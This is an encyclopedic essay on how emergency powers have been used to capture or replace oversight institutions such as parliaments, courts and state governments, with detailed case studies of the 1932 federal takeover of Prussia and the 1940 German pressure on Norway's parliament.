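# Emergency powers and the capture or replacement of oversight institutions

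## Emergency powers and the institutions that check them

Emergency powers are legal powers that let an authority act outside ordinary procedure for as long as a declared danger lasts. The danger may be a war, an insurrection, an epidemic, a flood or a financial collapse. France put the first modern provisions of this kind into its constitution in 1795, and about nine constitutions in ten now contain them. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts at least 137 countries that declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 99 countries were under a state of emergency.

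An oversight institution is a body whose task is to check those who hold power or run a dangerous activity: a legislature, court, auditor, electoral commission, inspector or testing agency. Emergency rule weakens such bodies to some degree almost everywhere, because consultation and review take time. Some governments and foreign occupiers have gone further, removing ministers, councillors, judges or electoral commissioners and choosing who took over their work. Six cases show how this happens: Prussia in 1932, Norway under German occupation from 1940, Pakistan at several points between 1954 and 2009, Iraq in 2003, a number of Michigan cities from 2011, and Tunisia since 2021.

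### What a declaration changes

The most immediate change is in who may make binding rules. Many constitutions let the head of state issue decrees during an emergency, so one office can order what normally takes an act of parliament. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the same book, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that 118 of 172 constitutions in 2017 let the government suspend basic rights, usually the rights to move, assemble, strike and publish. Some constitutions also rule out votes of no confidence, postpone elections or prolong the terms of constitutional judges until the emergency is over.

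The head of state could declare an emergency under 22 of the 37 constitutions that had emergency provisions in 1950, and under 129 of 159 in 2017. Slightly more than half of these constitutions (56 percent in 2017) require a second body, most often a chamber of the legislature, to approve the declaration.

Rules for ending an emergency are less developed. One such rule is a sunset, a date on which a power, or a body set up under it, ends unless renewed. In 2017, only 36 percent of constitutions both set a fixed term and required the legislature to approve any extension, though that was nearly double the share in 1979. *Permanent Emergency*, an article on constitutional design, calls the result an "exit problem" and cites the United States, where presidents routinely renew declarations and Congress and the courts seldom intervene. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger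 parliamentary majority for each successive extension, so that a progressively smaller minority can end the emergency.

These figures describe constitutional texts, which are a poor guide to conduct. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution from 0 (the tightest limits on the executive) to 1 (no effective limits). Democracies and autocracies both averaged 0.31. One explanation they consider is that autocrats overstep the limits their constitutions set. Hungary's 2011 constitution, written by an elected government, scored 0.71.

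Oversight institutions are vulnerable in an emergency because they can still obstruct the government or damage it politically. A legislature can refuse its consent or vote to end the emergency. A court can void an order or free a prisoner. Auditors and electoral commissions have no troops and can impose few sanctions, but they can publish findings that embarrass a government or make it lose an election.

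On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law, and an order banning political activity followed. He instructed the military to seize the National Assembly and Central Election Commission buildings. Under the constitution the president must lift martial law if a majority of the assembly's members demand it, so the declaration could last only if the members failed to meet. Enough of them reached the chamber that night to vote it down. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, a study of five countries, attributes the attempt's failure to mass mobilisation, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces.

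Only 15 percent of constitutional emergency provisions in 2017 expressly prohibited dissolving parliament, though some leaders, as Bjørnskov and Voigt note, have dissolved it simply to escape its oversight. Courts may not restrain the government until the emergency is over. In 1866, after the Civil War, the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Ex parte Milligan* that a military commission had no authority to try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open. But in *Korematsu*, decided in 1944 while the war against Japan continued, the court upheld the conviction of a Japanese American who had defied an order to leave his home area.

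### Capture and replacement

A government can stop an institution from checking it by capturing or replacing it. Capture means leaving the institution in place while bringing its appointments, budget, reporting line or publications under the control of those it should check. In Venezuela after 1999, for example, the electoral authority and the comptroller's office, which audits public spending, continued to exist under their own names. But according to the Israel Democracy Institute, President Hugo Chávez consolidated control over both once his new constitution was in force.

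Replacement means removing an institution or its members and installing a substitute body, meaning the person or group that takes over its work. India's constitution allows this through President's rule. If the national government concludes that a state can no longer govern itself constitutionally, it can dismiss the state's ministers and suspend or dissolve the elected assembly. The assembly's powers then pass to the national parliament, and a centrally appointed governor runs the administration. Bjørnskov and Voigt say this power is often misused.

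Replacement leaves more evidence than capture because it usually requires a formal act, which opponents can challenge. Capture can proceed through a series of appointments that each look lawful. The two are hard to distinguish when a ruler dismisses members one at a time and fills each vacancy with an ally, because the institution remains while its whole membership changes. The usual defence against both is removal protection, a legal rule that lets a government dismiss an official only for stated causes or by a stated procedure.

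### The commissioner and the founder

Some replacements are meant to be temporary, and the oldest way of judging them starts from their purpose. In the Roman Republic, a consul named a dictator for a particular task, and the appointment lapsed within six months. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, used this model to distinguish two kinds of dictator in *Die Diktatur* (1921). A "commissarial" dictator holds a commission from an existing authority and may suspend particular laws, but only to restore the conditions in which they can apply again. His authority ends with the task. A "sovereign" dictator treats the existing constitution as the obstacle and claims to act for the people's power to make a new one, so he accepts no duty to answer to the courts or parliament of the old.

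In practice the two can look alike for months. Both govern by decree and set elected bodies aside, and a ruler who intends to found a new order has good reason to call himself a commissioner. His stated purpose therefore proves little. Better evidence is who can revoke his commission, whether he changes permanent rules, and whether the people he removed ever return.

Schmitt soon lost interest in such limits. In *Political Theology* (1922) he wrote that "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", and argued that a constitution can name the person who decides but cannot usefully regulate what that person then does. Astrid Séville, writing in Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues' *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (2021), objects that this discards the option of setting legal conditions for emergencies in advance. She cites Germany's management of the pandemic as evidence that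 institutions can hold up when the legal framework is well designed.

The best-known attempt to write such conditions is *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), by the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter. He held that no democracy survives a mortal crisis without concentrating power for a time, and he set out eleven conditions under which it could do so and recover. Three apply to the start of emergency rule. It must be indispensable to preserving the state and its constitutional order, someone other than the future holder of the powers must decide to begin it, and the arrangement must include provision for its own end. Five apply to how the powers are used. The holders must keep within the law, depart from normal procedure no further than the crisis requires, make nothing permanent, include representatives of every group that supports the constitutional order, and remain answerable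 for each act. The last three apply to the end. Someone other than the holder must decide when to stop, the powers may not outlast the crisis, and the return to the earlier state of affairs must be as complete as possible.

The conditions that matter most for the cases are the second, that those who will hold emergency powers should not decide when to invoke them, and the matching condition for ending them. A person who stands to gain power is a bad judge of whether the danger justifies the gain. Most modern constitutions fail this test on their face, since the head of state declares the emergency and, in presidential systems, also runs it. A serious argument for this arrangement is that the executive usually has the best information and can act within hours. Rossiter had some sympathy for that argument. According to a review of his book in *Book Reviews and Notices*, he regarded the American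 presidency as in fact the reservoir of constitutional dictatorship, and wanted that role formally recognized, along with special means of holding the president to account. His first condition resembles the necessity doctrine, under which judges may uphold an otherwise unlawful act if it was indispensable to preserve the state.

### When the authority is foreign

An occupying authority is a foreign power that controls territory without having sovereignty over it. The territory's constitution does not authorize it to govern, so its limits come from international law. The basic rule, Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, requires the occupant to restore and maintain public order and civil life as far as possible, and to respect the laws in force in the country "unless absolutely prevented".

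The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 added detail in three articles that bear on oversight institutions:

- Article 47 concerns institutions. If the occupation brings changes to the government of the territory, or if local authorities strike an agreement with the occupant, the inhabitants keep all their rights under the convention. The article limits the effect of institutional change on people and does not itself forbid the change.
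- Article 54 concerns judges and officials. The occupant may not alter their status, punish them or coerce them if they refuse to serve for reasons of conscience. It keeps its right to remove public officials from their posts, and the sentence that reserves this right does not mention judges.
- Article 64 concerns laws and courts. Local criminal law stays in force unless it threatens the occupant's security or obstructs the convention, and local courts continue to apply it. The occupant may add provisions of its own where these are essential to its duties under the convention, to orderly government or to its security.

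Together, the rules make the occupant a caretaker, closer to Schmitt's commissioner than to his founder. But they leave a considerable gap, because an occupant may dismiss an official and none of the four articles settles who may choose the successor. Only the Hague rule existed when Norway was occupied in 1940, while all four articles applied in Iraq in 2003.

### Six questions for every case

The following questions apply to emergencies declared by a president, a general, a state governor or an invading army, although the laws governing them have little in common.

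1. Who declared the emergency, and under what law? If the authority cited an existing provision, others can test its acts against that provision. If it cited none, it depended on force or on later approval by a court.
2. Whom did it remove? This covers whether those people had removal protection and whether the authority respected it.
3. Who chose the substitute? A substitute picked by the people it should check starts out captured.
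4. What could the substitute do? Paying salaries and keeping records is a different mandate from selling public property or rewriting a constitution.
5. Who reviewed it? A reviewing court counts for less if the same authority has just changed its membership.
6. How did it end? The possibilities include a sunset, an election, a court judgment, defeat in war and no end at all.

### How often emergencies go with democratic decline

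The six cases cannot show how common these events are, because each was included for going as far as replacing an oversight institution, and most emergencies do not go that far. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) offers the nearest thing to a base rate. It studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

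Lührmann and Rooney described their design in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy using ratings from more than 3,000 country experts, collected by the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, and found 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They matched these cases with two sources on declared emergencies and allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality. Their estimate at that stage was 59 percent, so the figure has changed considerably between versions of the study. They also reported that where an emergency coincided with a significant decline, the democracy later collapsed in 86 percent of cases.

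The 75 percent increase is relative. If two democracies in a hundred began to decline in an ordinary year (a number chosen only for illustration), the increase would bring that to three or four. The outcome measured is a fall in the ratings of a whole political system, which may or may not involve the removal of judges or legislators.

Reverse causation is a harder problem. A government already dismantling its opposition will find reasons to declare an emergency, and the declaration will then appear in the data beside a decline it did not start. The first edition of the study, Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), as its title suggests, describes emergencies as a possible symptom of a sick democracy that may also make it sicker. Turkey fits that description. The emergency of 2016 brought mass dismissals and rule by decree, but Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency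 and Democratic Backsliding*, dates the start of the decline to 2011 and treats the emergency as having accelerated it. The crisis behind a declaration may also damage democracy in other ways. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers emergency powers as one path from terrorist attacks to democratic decline, but tentatively gives more weight to the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of populist politics. The Israel Democracy Institute's comparison cannot separate these effects either, because all five countries had already declined when the institute chose them.

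Natural disasters partly get around this problem, because a government does not cause an earthquake but may well have helped to cause a riot or a coup attempt. If declarations did the damage by themselves, democratic decline should also follow emergencies declared after disasters. Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 in a conference paper, *The abuse of emergency provisions*, and found that decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events but not with disasters. That counts against reading the 75 percent as the effect of the declaration itself. The risk seems to lie in emergencies that arise from political conflict, where a government has opponents it can use the powers against.

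*Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examines 853 declarations and classes 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. A declaration counted as unlawful if the government broke the constitution's rules in making it, exceeded its powers during it or let it run past the permitted term. Unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocratic governments. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that easier rules for declaring an emergency go with more declarations over natural disasters but not over political turmoil, so tighter rules may not help much in the situations where unlawful emergencies are more likely. The return to earlier conditions also appears to take longer when a declaration gives the executive substantially more power.

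Newer data should allow finer comparisons. *EmPower Data* (Stewart, 2024) records declarations of emergency and martial law from 1995 to 2022 and, where possible, the places governments targeted. For now, the result most relevant to oversight comes from Peltz, who found abuse less likely in democracies with an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government. Countries with these institutions probably have other protections too, so the finding does not prove that the courts and parties prevent abuse.

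## Prussia, 1932 to 1933: a federal commissioner replaces an elected government

On 20 July 1932 the German national government removed the ministers of Prussia, the largest German state, and took over their work. Prussia held about two thirds of the country's land and people, so whoever ran it commanded most of Germany's police and civil service. Its ministers were also a check on the national government. They cast part of Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat, the chamber through which the states took part in national lawmaking, and they answered to Prussia's own parliament, the Landtag. Germany still had an independent court for such disputes, and Prussia applied to it that evening.

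### Article 48

President Paul von Hindenburg acted under Article 48 of the Weimar Republic's 1919 constitution. Paragraph 1 let the president compel a state that failed to meet its duties under the national constitution or laws, by armed force if necessary. Under paragraph 2, if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, he could take the measures needed to restore them and could suspend seven basic rights. Paragraph 3 let the Reichstag, the national parliament, demand the repeal of his measures. Paragraph 5 called for a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

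Messer (1988), in *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten betreffend die Wiederherstellung der öffentlichen Sicherheit und Ordnung*, a legal study of the Prussian decree, explains why the choice of paragraph mattered. Most jurists of the time thought the president could completely depose a state government for breach of duty. The public-order power was more limited, but it required no fault on the state's part and judges reviewed its use less closely. The court fully examined whether a state had broken a duty, because that was a question of law. The president had discretion to decide whether disorder required action, and judges asked only if he had misused or exceeded that discretion.

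Scholars disagreed about how much of the constitution the public-order power let the president override. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote a leading commentary, held that the president could override only the seven rights and the rules that merely divided tasks among authorities. Carl Schmitt and Erwin Jacobi argued in 1924 that the president could override almost anything outside the constitution's core. Messer finds that the two positions differed little in practice. Both let the president shift powers from a state to the national government during an emergency, and neither let him abolish a state's basic organisation. Taking over Prussia's ministries looked like a shift of powers, but removing its government altogether was harder to describe that way.

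### A weak cabinet and a prepared decree

Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, had led Prussia for most of the time since 1920. At the state election of 24 April 1932 his coalition lost its majority. The Nazis rose from eight seats to 162 and the Communists won 57, so two parties hostile to the republic held 219 of the 423 seats, although they would not govern together. Twelve days before the vote, the outgoing majority had changed the Landtag's rules to require an absolute majority for a new minister-president even on the second ballot, where a simple majority had been enough. No candidate could win an absolute majority, so Braun's cabinet stayed on as a caretaker.

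This was lawful, but it left the cabinet weak. Braun had no majority for a budget, so he enacted one by decree on 14 July, using extra powers that a presidential emergency decree of August 1931 had given state governments. The cabinet therefore already depended on emergency powers granted by Hindenburg, who was about to remove it.

Franz von Papen had become German chancellor at the start of June. His right-wing cabinet had little support in the Reichstag, and he hoped to draw the Nazis into sharing responsibility. In mid-June he had the ban lifted on their paramilitary force, the SA. Street fighting worsened during the campaign for the 31 July Reichstag election. His government later gave the court a list of 461 violent clashes between 1 June and 20 July, with 82 dead. On 17 July the SA marched through a Communist stronghold in Altona, then a Prussian town beside Hamburg. Shots came from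 the rooftops, and the battle that followed killed 14 or 15 people, depending on the account. Papen's government cited the failure of the police there as proof that Prussia could not or would not act against the far left.

The plan to appoint a commissioner predated the Altona riot, which can only have supplied the occasion for carrying it out. Messer dates the decision to 11 July and the choice of 20 July as the day for action to 12 July. On 14 July, Papen took the drafts to Hindenburg, who signed them undated and left the chancellor to decide when to use them. The disorder was serious, and an earlier riot at Ohlau in Silesia may have influenced the president.

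According to Messer, Papen's cabinet intended the plan to give Prussia an executive that could act without the Landtag, to keep the Nazis from taking the Prussian government by themselves, and to reunite the Prussian and national governments as they had been under Bismarck. The reunion was a constitutional reform, and a measure that lapsed when order returned could not achieve it.

### The takeover

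In Tschentscher's English version, *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order*, the two-section decree appointed "the Chancellor" commissioner for Prussia. He could dismiss the Prussian ministers, take over the minister-president's work himself and put other people in charge of the ministries. The decree cited both the breach-of-duty and the public-order paragraphs and had no end date. Papen was therefore a commissioner without a fixed term, although Schmitt's theory treats that office as temporary.

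A companion decree put Berlin and the surrounding province under military authority. According to Raithel (2000), some historians stress its similarity to the Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933, which suspended basic rights throughout Germany.

At ten in the morning Braun's deputy and Carl Severing, the interior minister, heard the decrees read out at the chancellery. Papen declared Braun and Severing dismissed, took over Braun's duties himself and gave Severing's ministry to Franz Bracht, the mayor of Essen. He dismissed the other ministers too after they ignored his invitation to a cabinet meeting that afternoon. Severing had announced that he would yield only to force, and he yielded when officers appeared at his door. Soldiers detained Berlin's police chief and his closest staff, then released them that evening once they had renounced their posts in writing. Over the next few days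 the commissioners retired or suspended senior officials across Prussia, 105 of them by one count.

The Prussian ministers had already agreed that resistance was hopeless. Later critics blamed them for not calling a general strike like the one that had helped defeat a military coup in 1920. Messer answers that more than five million people were out of work, and that the army, which had stood aside in 1920, would certainly have intervened this time.

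The Reichstag could not demand the decree's repeal because Hindenburg had dissolved it in early June. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index of Reichstag proceedings, *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte*, lists a motion for repeal that the Social Democrat Rudolf Breitscheid and colleagues introduced after the July election. The new Reichstag had no working majority, and Hindenburg dissolved it in September.

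### The case before the State Court

The State Court in Leipzig decided disputes between a state and the national government. Prussia's ministers first asked it for a temporary order that would preserve their titles and their right to instruct Prussia's delegates in the Reichsrat, and stop the commissioners from making permanent appointments and dismissals. The judges refused on 25 July, reasoning that dividing Prussia's powers between two governments was especially likely to cause "confusion" in the life of the state. But in October they imposed such a division. Messer sees no contradiction, because the first ruling concerned only how to limit friction until the judges had heard the case.

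The main hearing began on 10 October and took six days. Anschütz was among the counsel for Prussia, and Schmitt, Jacobi and Carl Bilfinger appeared for the national government. Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist, argued against the national government. Historians usually describe him as counsel for his party's group in the Landtag, though Messer lists him with the lawyers for Bavaria. Bavaria and Baden had joined the case because, if the national government had the power to take over Prussia, it could take them over too.

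Papen's lawyers worked hard to prove a breach of duty, since that would have justified removing the cabinet completely. They made four main charges:

- A senior official in the interior ministry had negotiated with Communist deputies about a common front, and the Berlin police chief had shown similar sympathies. The judges replied that these men were subordinates, and that the national government had never complained to Prussia about them.
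- The coalition had changed the Landtag's rules to stay in office. The judges treated this as Prussia's internal affair.
- Severing had urged a crowd to chase out Papen's government on 31 July. That was polling day, so he was asking for votes.
- Severing had been too soft on the Communists. He had sometimes declined measures that his officials suggested, but nobody had shown that he lacked proper reasons.

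The judges therefore found no breach. Ernst Rudolf Huber, a jurist sympathetic to the national government, objected that they had tested each charge separately without considering them together.

The judges did, however, consider the conditions for using the public-order power plainly met, since opposing armed groups were fighting in the streets. They did not regard Papen's wider political aims as an abuse of that power, because the decree also served to restore order. His lawyers argued that the dismissals were a kind of suspension, but Papen had removed the ministers outright in his letters to them, and the judges read the decree as authorising permanent measures.

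They then set a limit based on two other articles of the constitution. Article 17 entitled each state to a government that came from the state itself, even if it was only a caretaker. Article 63 provided that members of the state governments would represent the states in the Reichsrat. If Papen's appointees had represented Prussia there, the national government would have controlled votes in a chamber meant to give the states influence over that government.

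The judgment of 25 October divided the powers of Prussia's government between the commissioner and the dismissed ministers. The commissioner could run the ministries, command the police and make permanent appointments, although Schmitt himself had doubted in 1924 that the public-order power extended to a state's authority over its officials. The ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat and in its dealings with the Landtag and the other states.

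### A line without an enforcer

After the ruling, Papen kept control of Prussia's police, money and staff. Huber had first feared that the ruling endangered the national government's supremacy, but he later concluded that it had favoured that government and left the Prussian ministers with honorary functions. The chronology in Weimarer Republik's *October 1932* records that the commissioners carried on as before.

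Hans Kelsen, a jurist who had helped design Austria's constitutional court, criticised the judgment that year in the journal *Die Justiz* because the judges had found part of the decree unconstitutional without annulling it. The ministers had a legal right, but the commissioner still had the offices and staff they needed to exercise it. Article 19 of the constitution made this worse by entrusting enforcement of the court's judgments to the president, who had signed the decree. The judges also warned that the president could remove the ministers entirely if they exceeded their remaining powers, but set no comparable penalty for the commissioner if he exceeded his.

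Johannes Heckel criticised the reasoning on different grounds, arguing that the public-order power allowed emergency rule alongside a state government but never against it. That reading alone would have protected Prussia, but Heckel also held that the president had an unwritten right to supervise the constitution, which could justify the same intervention with fewer limits.

The best defence of the ruling is that a complete victory for Prussia could have benefited the Nazis, who were the largest party in the Landtag and might have formed a majority with the Catholic Centre Party and the nationalists. If the judges had restored the Prussian government's full powers, that coalition would have taken over the police on its first day. Because the ruling split those powers, any new Prussian government would have had only the right of representation while the commissioner stayed. Messer adds that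 Braun's worn-out cabinet could no longer have defended the republic in any case.

This is a persuasive account of the risks in October 1932, but it relied on the Nazis staying out of national office, because the July decree had given the commissioner's powers to whoever was chancellor.

### One seat out of three

Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Under the July decree, Hitler would also have become commissioner for Prussia. A new decree, which Tschentscher translates in *Ordinance of the President About the Commissioner for the State of Prussia*, instead gave that post to Papen, now vice-chancellor, effective the same day. Hermann Göring, a leading Nazi, took charge of the Prussian interior ministry, which controlled the police.

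Hitler obtained a new Reichstag election for 5 March and wanted Prussia to elect a new Landtag on the same day, which required dissolving the existing one. Under the Prussian constitution, the Landtag could vote to dissolve itself, or a panel of three could dissolve it by majority. The panel consisted of the minister-president, the president of the Landtag and the president of the State Council, the chamber that represented Prussia's provinces. Because the minister-president's seat on the panel concerned relations with the Landtag, the court's division of powers left it with Braun, who had lost control of the administration six months earlier.

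The Landtag rejected a Nazi motion to dissolve itself. According to Kitchen's *Nazi Germany*, the panel then also refused to dissolve it. Braun and Konrad Adenauer, the president of the State Council and later West Germany's first chancellor, outvoted Hans Kerrl, the Nazi president of the Landtag. The powers that Huber called honorary had blocked the election the government wanted.

On 6 February 1933, Hindenburg issued a decree transferring to the commissioner, "until further notice", the powers that the October judgment had left to the Prussian ministers (*Ordinance of the President to Restore Organized Government in Prussia*, translated by Tschentscher). His stated ground was that Prussia's conduct towards the judgment had caused "confusion", the same word the judges had used in July 1932 to justify refusing a temporary order. The decree rested solely on the breach-of-duty paragraph but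 identified no duty that Prussia had broken. Papen countersigned it on the chancellor's behalf, and so approved the transfer of Braun's powers to himself as commissioner.

The decree did not mention the panel, but the seat on it came with the powers. Papen took Braun's place and sided with Kerrl, giving them two of the three votes, so Adenauer's objection could no longer prevent the dissolution.

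| Seat on the panel | Before the decree | After the decree |
|---|---|---|
| Minister-president | Braun, against | Papen, for |
| President of the Landtag | Kerrl, for | Kerrl, for |
| President of the State Council | Adenauer, against | Adenauer, opposed |
| Outcome | Landtag stays | Landtag dissolved |

The government captured the panel by replacing Braun. The panel's three members had divided two to one, so replacing one member of the majority was enough to reverse the result. The government did not have to abolish the panel, alter its voting rule or change anyone's mind.

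Prussia sued again, but the State Court gave no ruling before Prussia voted on 5 March. The file list in the Bundesarchiv's *Reichskommissar für das Land Preußen* includes papers on the case and an essay by the jurist Walter Jellinek on a dissolution of the Landtag by the national government.

Göring became minister-president in April 1933. Hindenburg repealed the original decree on 30 June, nearly a year after signing it, but Braun and his ministers never returned to office.

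## Norway, 1940 to 1945: an occupier presses a parliament and replaces a supreme court

German forces invaded Norway on 9 April 1940 and quickly took Oslo, but the country's lawful leaders had escaped. The king, the cabinet and about a hundred members of parliament had left by train that morning. Over the summer the occupiers tried to get parliament's remaining leaders to depose the king and cabinet and approve a replacement. When those talks failed, the occupiers appointed ministers themselves. One of these ministers gave himself a say in how long judges could serve. The whole Supreme Court resigned in December, and he replaced the judges, nearly all of them with members of Norway's Nazi party.

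### The Elverum authorization

On the evening of the invasion the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, met in a school at Elverum, north-east of Oslo, and handed its decision-making powers to the government. Ministers could take any measures they judged necessary for the country's security and future, until they and the Storting's presiding board could confer and call the next ordinary session. According to *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*, the Storting's own account of the occupation, the parliament's president, Carl Joachim Hambro, drafted the text and the members adopted it without a formal vote.

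The constitution did not provide for such a transfer. Svensk Tidskrift's *Norges tragik 1940*, a 1946 Swedish article on the findings of Norway's post-war commission of inquiry, adds that no committee examined the text and that apparently nobody debated it. Only necessity could justify the transfer. But the authorization served to defend the existing order and was to lapse once parliament could meet, so the cabinet was a commissioner in Schmitt's sense.

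It also put lawful authority beyond German reach. Hambro had said at Elverum, with the members' unanimous support, that the king and cabinet might go abroad if they could not otherwise govern freely. They left for Britain on 7 June. Two days later the foreign minister, Halvdan Koht, announced the departure on the radio and cited the Elverum statement (*Kongen og regjeringen forlater landet*, 1940).

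### A council that only administered

Vidkun Quisling led Nasjonal Samling, a National Socialist party that had never won a seat in the Storting. He staged a coup on the day of the invasion, but it failed and he stepped down within days. *Sacrificing the Pig in the Temple*, Hans Petter Graver's (2022) study of the wartime Supreme Court, describes how the chief justice, Paal Berg, took the lead in finding an alternative. In mid-April, with German agreement, the court named an Administrative Council of seven under a county governor, Ingolf Elster Christensen.

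The Germans wanted the council to act as a rival government. Its members insisted they were only running the civil administration of the occupied districts, and the Germans accepted this while fighting continued in the north. On 24 April Hitler gave Reichskommissar Josef Terboven "supreme governmental authority" in Norway, including the power to make law by order.

The commission of inquiry later approved of the council's work. It found that neither the council nor its members had encroached on the king's constitutional rights, and that the council had given Norwegians a pause they needed before they could build up resistance. The council's membership caused resentment, because nobody on it came from the labour movement. Landsorganisasjonen's *Granskningskomiteens innstillinger* (1946), the trade-union federation's inquiry report, found that this helped a group of union officials who favoured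 working with Nasjonal Samling gain a following.

### What the presiding board agreed to in June

Norwegian forces capitulated on 8 June, and on 13 June the Germans opened talks on a new government, to be called the Council of the Realm. They wanted it to have a formal mandate from parliament. With Hambro abroad, they dealt with the other members of the presiding board, led by Magnus Nilssen, a Labour Party veteran, and with members of the Administrative Council. By the end of the month the board had accepted these terms:

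- The board would declare the king unable to perform his functions, remove the cabinet of Johan Nygaardsvold and revoke the Elverum authorization.
- A Council of the Realm would take over the functions of both king and cabinet.
- The Storting would meet to give the council its powers. Members who had left the country could not attend, and these included Hambro, the Storting's president.
- If the king did not agree to abdicate within fourteen days, the board would try to get the Storting to remove the royal house.

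The board gave way in stages. France was collapsing as the negotiators met, and on 17 June its new leader, Marshal Pétain, asked for an armistice. Jacob Worm-Müller, a firm supporter of the exiled government, said on London radio in 1941 that until 17 June the negotiators had refused to do more than suspend the king until the peace. In his account, printed in Virksomme ord's *Riksrådsforhandlingene II*, they agreed that night to ask the king to abdicate. The next day, Terboven used the concession to make them sign a promise to vote for the king's removal if he refused.

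The board expected something in return. The historian Øystein Sørensen, who wrote a book on the talks, explains in the University of Oslo's *Norway in 1940* that one condition was to keep Quisling out of power and another was to replace Terboven's office with a more modest one. France had been beaten within weeks, and Germany seemed quite likely to win the war, in which case the king and cabinet would never come back. Even if Germany lost, the board wanted the best available terms for the years of occupation.

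### The king's refusal

The board wrote to the king on 27 June. Haakon VII (1940) refused on 8 July in *Mine plikter ("Kongens nei")*, most of which dealt with the constitution.

The board had argued that the king could not carry out his functions because he was outside the country. He answered that Article 11 of the constitution let him stay abroad for six months without the Storting's consent, and for longer with it. He had been gone for one month, and at Elverum the Storting had agreed to a move abroad without setting a time limit.

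His second objection was that the plan excluded the members who were still free to decide and left the vote entirely to those under German pressure. In 1814, he pointed out, the Storting had instead refused to accept members from districts that foreign troops occupied. Parliament could withdraw its confidence in the cabinet, but only if it acted freely and nobody had arbitrarily excluded any of its members.

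He also doubted that the new council would hold any real power. Germany had just announced that foreign states could not keep diplomats in Oslo and that its foreign ministry would conduct Norway's foreign policy. The council would therefore lack some of the king's constitutional functions even on paper. Haakon said he would step down if he could be sure that most Norwegians supported the board, but nobody could establish that under occupation.

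### The September vote

The talks lapsed for the rest of the summer, but the four largest parties, like the board, wanted an arrangement. On 20 August they wrote to the board promising to put all their efforts into cooperating with the administrative authorities and the occupying power. A dissenting member of the union inquiry quoted the letter to show how widespread this attitude had been.

When the talks resumed in September, Terboven's negotiator demanded that the party groups produce a two-thirds majority for the German terms before the Storting itself met, according to another of Worm-Müller's talks, *Riksrådsforhandlingene IV*. The groups voted on 10 September. Members said first whether they could accept an arrangement under which the king and royal house stepped down, and then whether they could accept it if this lasted only until the peace. Svensk Tidskrift reprinted the commission's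 count:

| Party | Step down: yes–no | Step down until the peace: yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 33–27 | 35–25 |
| Conservatives | 8–23 | 15–16 |
| Liberals | 0–20 | 8–12 |
| Agrarians | 8–8 | 16–0 |
| Christian People's Party | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Other | 1–0 | 1–0 |
| Total | 50–80 | 75–55 |

Making the king's removal temporary added 25 votes, all but two from outside the Labour Party. Labour members gave in another way, by agreeing to follow a majority. Asked whether they would vote for his permanent removal if most of the Storting favoured it, they said yes by 51 to 9, so at least 18 who opposed permanent removal were prepared to join a majority for it.

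Even the larger total fell short of two thirds, or 87 of the 130 votes. The vote was also purely advisory, and some twenty members from northern Norway had not yet arrived, according to Archontology's *Norway*, a reference work on office-holders. *Riksrådsforhandlingene V* (Worm-Müller, 1941) reports that the majority against deposing the king grew when these members arrived.

The board kept negotiating until 17 September. Accounts of the breakdown differ in emphasis. Svensk Tidskrift reports that the board would not accept more than three Nasjonal Samling members on the council. Worm-Müller, in *Riksrådsforhandlingene VI*, blames the Germans' refusal to give guarantees that the Norwegians considered essential. Quisling had meanwhile been in Berlin, where he persuaded Hitler's chancellery to back his party.

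### 25 September

In a radio address on 25 September, Terboven admitted that the negotiations had failed, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Decrees in Norway* (1940), a New Zealand press report. He declared the royal house abolished, dissolved the political parties and named thirteen ministers. Stortinget counts nine of them as members of Nasjonal Samling, the one party he allowed to continue. The ministers headed the Norwegian ministries, but they got their authority from Terboven and worked under his supervision.

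In the same speech, Terboven claimed that the Storting had deposed the king by a two-thirds majority. The Storting had not met, and its party groups had voted 80 to 50 against permanently removing the king. Terboven had enough force to appoint ministers without parliament, so the false claim suggests that he still saw some value in its approval.

### Did the talks protect parliament?

After the war, a commission of seven people from outside parliament investigated how the Storting, the cabinet, the Supreme Court and the Administrative Council had behaved in 1940. It published its main findings at the end of 1946. The commission approved of the Elverum authorization but held that the board's proposals in the June talks were unconstitutional. It concluded that necessity could not entitle the Storting to make changes on that scale, and that the proposals were not politically defensible either.

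The commission accepted that the board had acted from a sense of responsibility for the country. It severely criticised the wider membership, calling it "a sad fact" that between 90 and 100 members had given way in September. That figure is higher than any single vote for the German terms, so it presumably includes members who would only have followed a majority. The commission also criticised Christensen for being too eager for an arrangement. Two cabinet ministers in Stockholm had supported the board's concessions for part of June, and the commission thought this should have affected their posts.

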